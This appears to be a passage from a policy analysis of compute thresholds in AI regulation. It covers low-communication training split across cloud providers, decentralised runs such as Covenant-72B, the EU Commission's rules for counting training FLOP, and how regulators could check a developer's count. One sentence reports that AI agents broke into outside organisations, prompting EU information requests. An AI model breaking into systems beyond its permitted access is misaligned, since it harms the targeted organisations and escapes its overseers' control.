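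Douillard, Rush and colleagues found smaller losses in performance. With eight learners, a model with 9 billion weights averaged 68.0 per cent on text tests, against 67.8 for conventional training, and 55.3 per cent on image tests, against 56.2. A smaller model did about equally well with two, four or eight learners and slightly worse with sixteen. The method also seems to improve relative to conventional training as the amount of data increases. For a model with 2 billion weights, it was a little behind after 26 billion tokens and a little ahead after 1.3 trillion.

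The largest of the quality tests trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3×10^22 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the example run. A developer about to spend $418 million would want evidence from much larger models, because a loss of quality that appears only at scale would be very expensive to discover on day eighty. The trend with size is reassuring, but the evidence for it comes from the company that developed the method.

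If there is a loss, it also makes splitting a run a poor way to stay under a compute threshold. Low-communication training reduces the traffic between chips, but the number of operations stays the same or rises slightly. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that chips still matter for policy in general, because the new methods change how a developer can use compute without reducing how much it needs.

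### The largest runs across separate owners

Small companies and volunteer networks have gone further than the large laboratories in training across machines with different owners, because they have no large data centres of their own. They train over the ordinary internet, often with contributors who have never met. Kryś and colleagues call training with no central coordinator *decentralised*, and reserve *distributed* for training that a single organisation coordinates across several distant sites. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. The four-provider example is distributed training in Kryś and colleagues' sense, since one developer is in charge, but the machines have different owners, as in a volunteer network.

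The table lists three of these runs. The FLOP figures use the estimate of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | Training compute | Share of 10^25 FLOP | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 at once | 6×10^22 | 1/170 | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 at once | 4.8×10^23 | 1/21 | 1/210 |
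| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 over the run | 2.6×10^22 | 1/390 | 1/3,900 |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s. Each group of chips worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent around eight minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 82 per cent of the time.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of this kind to date. Each participant contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and sent an update after every 20 minutes of training alone. Participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in the update, each compressed to 2 bits, and added the rest to later updates. Each exchange was therefore more than 146 times smaller than a full one. Because participants also exchanged updates only every thirtieth step, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400.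 An exchange took 70 seconds on connections of 500 megabits per second or less, and the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing.

The finished model compared fairly well with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much data. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against LLaMA-2's 65.6, and 80.6 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the two models were trained on different data. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so the result shows that the method works but falls far short of a frontier model.

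Other attempts have gone worse. Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that another group had trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers and guessing would score about 25 per cent.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. Most participants had consumer graphics cards too small to hold the model, so each held only one of seven stages and passed its results to the next. The researchers compressed this traffic about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run still achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. The model's error stayed close to that of a conventional run.

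In these runs, separately owned machines trained one model in parallel, which answers the question Ball left open, at least for small models. Whether this would work at the scale of the example run is still unknown. Covenant-72B used about 160 B200s at a time, while each provider in the example would supply 21,750 H100s. Covenant-72B's total compute was about a twentieth of the European threshold and about a 630th of the example run.

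### Epoch AI's estimate of the gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. The compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

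Epoch AI does not expect decentralized training to reach frontier scale this decade. It thinks the techniques could be extended that far and that the difficulty is gathering enough chips. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulated proteins, reached a peak speed that would give about 2×10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The $30 billion at which Epoch AI values Bitcoin's infrastructure would buy enough AI chips for 3×10^27 FLOP, though it is hard to see volunteers spending that much on training a model.

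The shortage of chips would not affect a developer that can pay four cloud companies. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore good evidence that volunteers will not soon pass the American threshold, but weak evidence about the four-provider run. Its technical finding is more relevant to that run. Each of the four sites would have the fast internal network of a normal data centre, and only four copies of the model would need to stay synchronised. This is much easier than synchronising twenty small groups of chips over ordinary internet lines.

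A rough calculation suggests that the connections would be affordable. Douillard, Rush and colleagues calculate that Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit compression needs 0.17 gigabits per second to train a model of 5 billion weights across eight data centres, assuming five-second steps and chips that compute 95 per cent of the time. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a trillion weights would need about 34 gigabits per second, which a few business connections could carry. But no one has published a low-communication run with a model of that size, and the quality of the resulting model is much less certain than the traffic.

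### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

The calculations so far concern pre-training, which needs the most communication. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, and the machines that do this don't need to communicate with each other. They only need updated weights from time to time, and those weights can be a few steps old.

Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines produced attempts, using about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights, according to Epoch AI. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though they note that a more general flaw in the training could be the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single centralised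 set-up.

A large developer could conveniently split reinforcement learning between providers, updating the model's weights on one provider's cluster and renting spare machines from others to produce attempts. It would send those machines a new two-terabyte copy of the weights at intervals. They would do much the same work as when they answer users, which providers already host separately from training. The model would be trained with compute from several companies, even though all its pre-training took place at one. Transformer reports that a shift towards reinforcement learning might push companies to spread training more widely, though Erdil cautions that researchers understand this kind of training less well.

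This arrangement also makes the total harder to define, because it depends on whether producing the attempts counts as training. BIS's 2024 proposal listed reinforcement learning as training but did not specify whether that included producing the attempts.

### When a developer would want to

Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication methods make it "significantly more feasible" to split a run in parallel across cloud providers, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They expect electricity shortages to push the largest companies towards training across several sites. The biggest runs could need five gigawatts or more by 2030, which is difficult to find in one place. Utilities may prefer smaller loads in different regions, and Epoch AI notes that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process.

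These reasons explain why a developer would use several *sites*, but a company that builds its own data centres, or rents from one provider with many, can spread a run without involving a second provider. Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single large campus when they can, because using several sites adds points of failure, complicates the software and requires permits from more authorities. It thinks developers will turn to multiple sites mostly for clusters above ten gigawatts.

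The example run is far below that size. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres of late 2025, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana, had around 300,000 H100-equivalents. At the example's 40 per cent of peak speed, a site like that could perform about 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days. A developer with access to the whole site could therefore train a model at ten times the American threshold without using a second provider. A large developer would need to divide a run of 3×10^26 FLOP only if its other work had already filled its big clusters.

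A newer company is more likely to be short of chips at any one provider, since the largest clusters tend to go to customers that sign contracts years ahead. It might find 20,000 chips at each of four smaller providers more easily than 87,000 at one. But it would need $418 million for computing alone, plus engineers able to run a method that nobody has publicly tested at that scale. The best-known start-ups in decentralised training had together raised about $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, or about a third of the computing cost.

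## Whether a developer's own count can be trusted and checked

When a developer splits a run among four providers, only the developer can add up the shares. A reporting duty on developers therefore makes up for the providers' partial records only if the developer counts correctly and someone else can detect a wrong count. The most detailed official instructions for counting are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

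### What the European count includes

As a general rule, a developer counts all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then classify common activities under this rule.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | yes, including examples the developer discards |
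| Training existing weights that the developer starts from or merges | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Testing and red-teaming | no |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no |
| Training the "parent" model used in distillation | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | no |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | no |

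If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. Similar reasoning probably applies to reinforcement learning, where machines at a second provider might produce the model's attempts at a task. The guidelines do not mention that arrangement, but the attempts are private training data that the model generates.

The line on distillation leaves open a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos wanted regulators to close. A developer could train a parent model with 3×10^26 FLOP, keep it private, and release a smaller model trained on the parent's answers with 5×10^24 FLOP. Generating those answers would count towards the smaller model's total, but training the parent would not.

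The Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's finished model as the developer of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the example run of 3×10^26 FLOP, that limit is 10^26 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. If the original developer keeps its total secret, a company that modifies the example model could therefore take on a developer's duties after using one-thirtieth as much compute.

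The rule also leaves a small gap when unrelated companies train the same model. One could train it with 9×10^24 FLOP and another could continue with 2.9×10^24, for a total of about 1.2×10^25. Under the one-third test, neither would have to notify the Commission, although the model is past the threshold. This gap doesn't exist if the second company works on the first one's behalf, because the Commission then treats all the training as part of one model's lifecycle.

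### Two ways to estimate the total

The guidelines' hardware method, which produced the figures for the example run, multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed per chip and the share of peak achieved. If the chips differ, the peak speed is an average weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results, as a run split sequentially across providers requires.

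The architecture method does not use hardware data. For many language models, it estimates six operations per weight per token. That formula suits only dense models, in which every weight is used to process every token. For other models, developers have to calculate the operations in one full pass through the network and multiply by the number of passes.

Developers may estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and count every operation equally, whatever number format the chips use. They should make the estimate before pre-training starts. If it is above 10^25 FLOP, the notice to the Commission should give the figure to two significant digits and describe the method. If it is below, they should keep monitoring the total during training. The guidelines do not list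 cloud suppliers' names among the details the notice should include.

### Four suppliers with four kinds of chip

Suppose the four providers in the example supply different chips for a hundred days. The speeds for the Google and Amazon chips are round figures for illustration.

| Provider | Chip | Peak FLOP per second | Number of chips | Training compute at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nvidia H100 | 1.0×10^15 | 21,750 | 7.5×10^25 FLOP |
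| B | Nvidia B200 | 2.25×10^15 | 9,650 | 7.5×10^25 FLOP |
| C | Google TPU | 0.9×10^15 | 24,150 | 7.5×10^25 FLOP |
| D | Amazon Trainium | 0.7×10^15 | 31,050 | 7.5×10^25 FLOP |

The 86,600 chips have a weighted average peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the formula gives 3.0×10^26 FLOP. A developer who mistakenly used the plain average of the four speeds, 1.2×10^15, would get 3.6×10^26, which is 20% too high.

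Utilisation has a larger effect and is harder to determine. The assumed figure is 50 per cent in the Commission's worked example of the hardware method and 40 per cent in the example run.

| Assumed share of peak | Total for the run |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3×10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 3.0×10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 3.8×10^26 FLOP |

The highest figure is two-thirds above the lowest, but a developer that reported 3.0×10^26 would still be within the 30 per cent margin if the true share were 30 or 50 per cent. The share may also differ between providers. If providers A and C reached 45 per cent, D 40 and B only 30, the true total would still be 3.0×10^26, but a developer that averaged the percentages across all its chips would get 3.1×10^26. Counting each provider separately avoids this small error.

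The phrase "GPU utilisation" can cause a worse mistake because it has two meanings. It can mean the share of a chip's peak operations that the chip performs, but common monitoring software uses it for the share of time in which the chip is doing any work. That share of time can be close to 100 per cent even when the chip performs far fewer operations than its peak. A developer that put a 95 per cent reading from this software into the formula would report 7.1×10^26 FLOP, more than twice the true amount.

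None of these mistakes could bring the example run under the American or European threshold. The chips would have to average 13 per cent of peak to bring it under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and 1.3 per cent to bring it under the European one. Utilisation matters for runs close to a threshold, as one of the Commission's examples shows. The Commission estimates that an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s took about 10^23 FLOP, the level above which it generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The unrounded result is 1.08×10^23, assuming the chips ran at 50 per cent of peak. At 46 per cent, the model would be just below that level.

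The architecture method gives an independent check because its result does not depend on who owned the chips. If a developer's hardware estimate is half its architecture estimate, it has got the hours, the utilisation, or the number of weights or tokens wrong. The check is weaker for unusual network designs. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies on the AI Act, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and calls for standard methods.

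### What the Commission can demand, and from whom

The developer's obligations began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the obligations began, so the Commission may not yet be able to require a count for some older models.

The Commission's first tool is a request for the documents the Act makes developers keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess their compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. Those documents must state the compute used to train the model, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. Metered energy use would be a useful check on the compute figure. But a developer that does not know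 its energy use may estimate it from its compute, and the two figures would then agree even if the compute figure were wrong.

The Commission can also ask the developer for its contracts, invoices and usage logs from all four suppliers. Under Article 91, it can send these requests only to the model's developer, and the developer or its representative has to answer, according to the copy published by Blue Note Logic. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can receive requests only about their own models. If the developer left one supplier out of its answer, the Commission could not use this power to get that supplier's records directly.

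If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access it may require, which can include source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and it may appoint outside experts after checking their contracts with developers over at least the previous twelve months. These powers are strong for testing what a model can do but less useful for checking its training compute. An expert can tell from the weights how large the model is, but not how many tokens it processed in training. The machines that host the model may also belong to a different provider from those that trained it.

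The European Commission's text of Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Refusing a request or supplying misleading information can also bring a fine. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

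The EU has few staff to check a developer's count. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* (Financial Express) reports that the EU announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Comparing one developer's invoices with its training logs would not need many people, but the same office also has to examine security, copyright and dangerous capabilities.

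### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission used its new power within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates this to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One, for developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, covered copyright. Neither set, as described, included questions about compute. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), some recipients were Chinese companies, and the requests do not mean that the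 Commission has found any infringement.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after AI agents broke into outside organisations over the summer. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. This shows that the Commission does not simply accept what developers send it. It is also building secure environments to test models itself, so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements, etailment reports. But these efforts concern how models behave, and there is no public sign that the Commission has recalculated anyone's training compute or fined a developer for getting it wrong.

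### What outsiders and auditors can see

The public can check very little, because the leading developers do not appear to have published compute figures for their 2026 models. Meta's Llama 3 405B, an older model with public weights, is easier to assess. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Notifying the Commission does not make a count public either, because the Commission must protect confidential business information.

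American states rely more on auditors. Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how its auditors treat compute. An auditor who asked about compute could compare the company's answer with its invoices, but the law firms that have summarised the act do not describe a power to obtain records from the company's cloud providers. The audit duty also applies only to companies the law covers, so a developer that wrongly decided it was below 10^26 FLOP would not hire an auditor who might catch the error.

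The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could check a company's compute records as part of its internal controls, but would have little reason to, because no federal duty currently depends on a training run's total compute.

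### The cases that developer duties miss

An honest miscount is the least worrying kind because it changes the legal result only near a threshold. With a 30 per cent margin, a developer could report 7.7×10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was just over 10^25. It might also forget a month of fine-tuning at a second provider, or the compute used to generate synthetic data that it discarded. Provider invoices would help the developer remember such work, but they would help less with utilisation because they record hours, not operations. The best evidence is the developer's own token count and training logs, which the Commission can request.

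Provider records can help a regulator catch a developer that deliberately under-reports by omitting a provider, but they are less useful when the developer understates how efficiently its chips ran. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP equally between two providers. If it left one out and claimed 7.5×10^25, a regulator that obtained the missing provider's bill could disprove the claim at once. The developer could instead declare all its chip-hours truthfully but claim that the chips reached 25 per cent of peak when they reached 40, which gives 9.4×10^25. Both providers' invoices would match the false report. To disprove it, the regulator would need readings of how busy the chips were, which only some providers collect, or the number of tokens the model processed.

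The example run is much harder to lie about. The developer would have to conceal three of its four suppliers to get under 10^26 FLOP, and even then its count would not fall below 10^25. A large company would also have trouble concealing suppliers. Anthropic's prospectus names its main ones, and many engineers and accountants at such a company would know the true total. The Commission has a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a separate channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. An employee who reported a missing supplier would give the Commission the name it needs to send the developer a precise request.

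Fines deter large developers more than small ones. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent is €600 million, which exceeds the example run's computing bill of $418 million. A start-up without revenue faces a maximum fine of €15 million, or about 4 per cent of that bill. The threat of losing the European market probably gives the start-up a stronger reason to report honestly.

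Provider records would help most with a developer the regulator has never heard of, because the regulator can't send an information request to a company it doesn't know about. If one provider reported an unfamiliar customer with 21,750 H100s, that would give the regulator enough reason to ask questions, even without an exact count. Without such reports, the regulator will probably learn of the company only when it releases a model or an insider comes forward. The AI Office sent its copyright questions to more than 30 companies, so it can reach well beyond the most famous ones, but presumably only because those companies already had models on the market.

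Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, wants regulators to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it would not help regulators find new developers.

Under the European guidelines, a foreign developer that clearly excludes the EU from its model's market owes no report, even if it is well known and counts its compute perfectly. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the Commission treats that company as the model's developer. The company would have to account for a training run it did not carry out and whose logs it may never have seen. It might get a rough figure from the architecture method if it knew the model's size and the amount of training data.

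If nobody brings the model to Europe, the developer does not have to report the training run, even if it took place in a European data centre. Provider records could fill this gap wherever the host is within a government's jurisdiction, as the 2024 American proposal would have done for foreign customers. The useful evidence would be the customer's identity, the chip-hours booked and the customer's own statement of the planned total. If all four hosts were also abroad and beyond the government's reach, the government would have to rely on chip export records, which show how much compute the hosts could supply but not what anyone trained with it.
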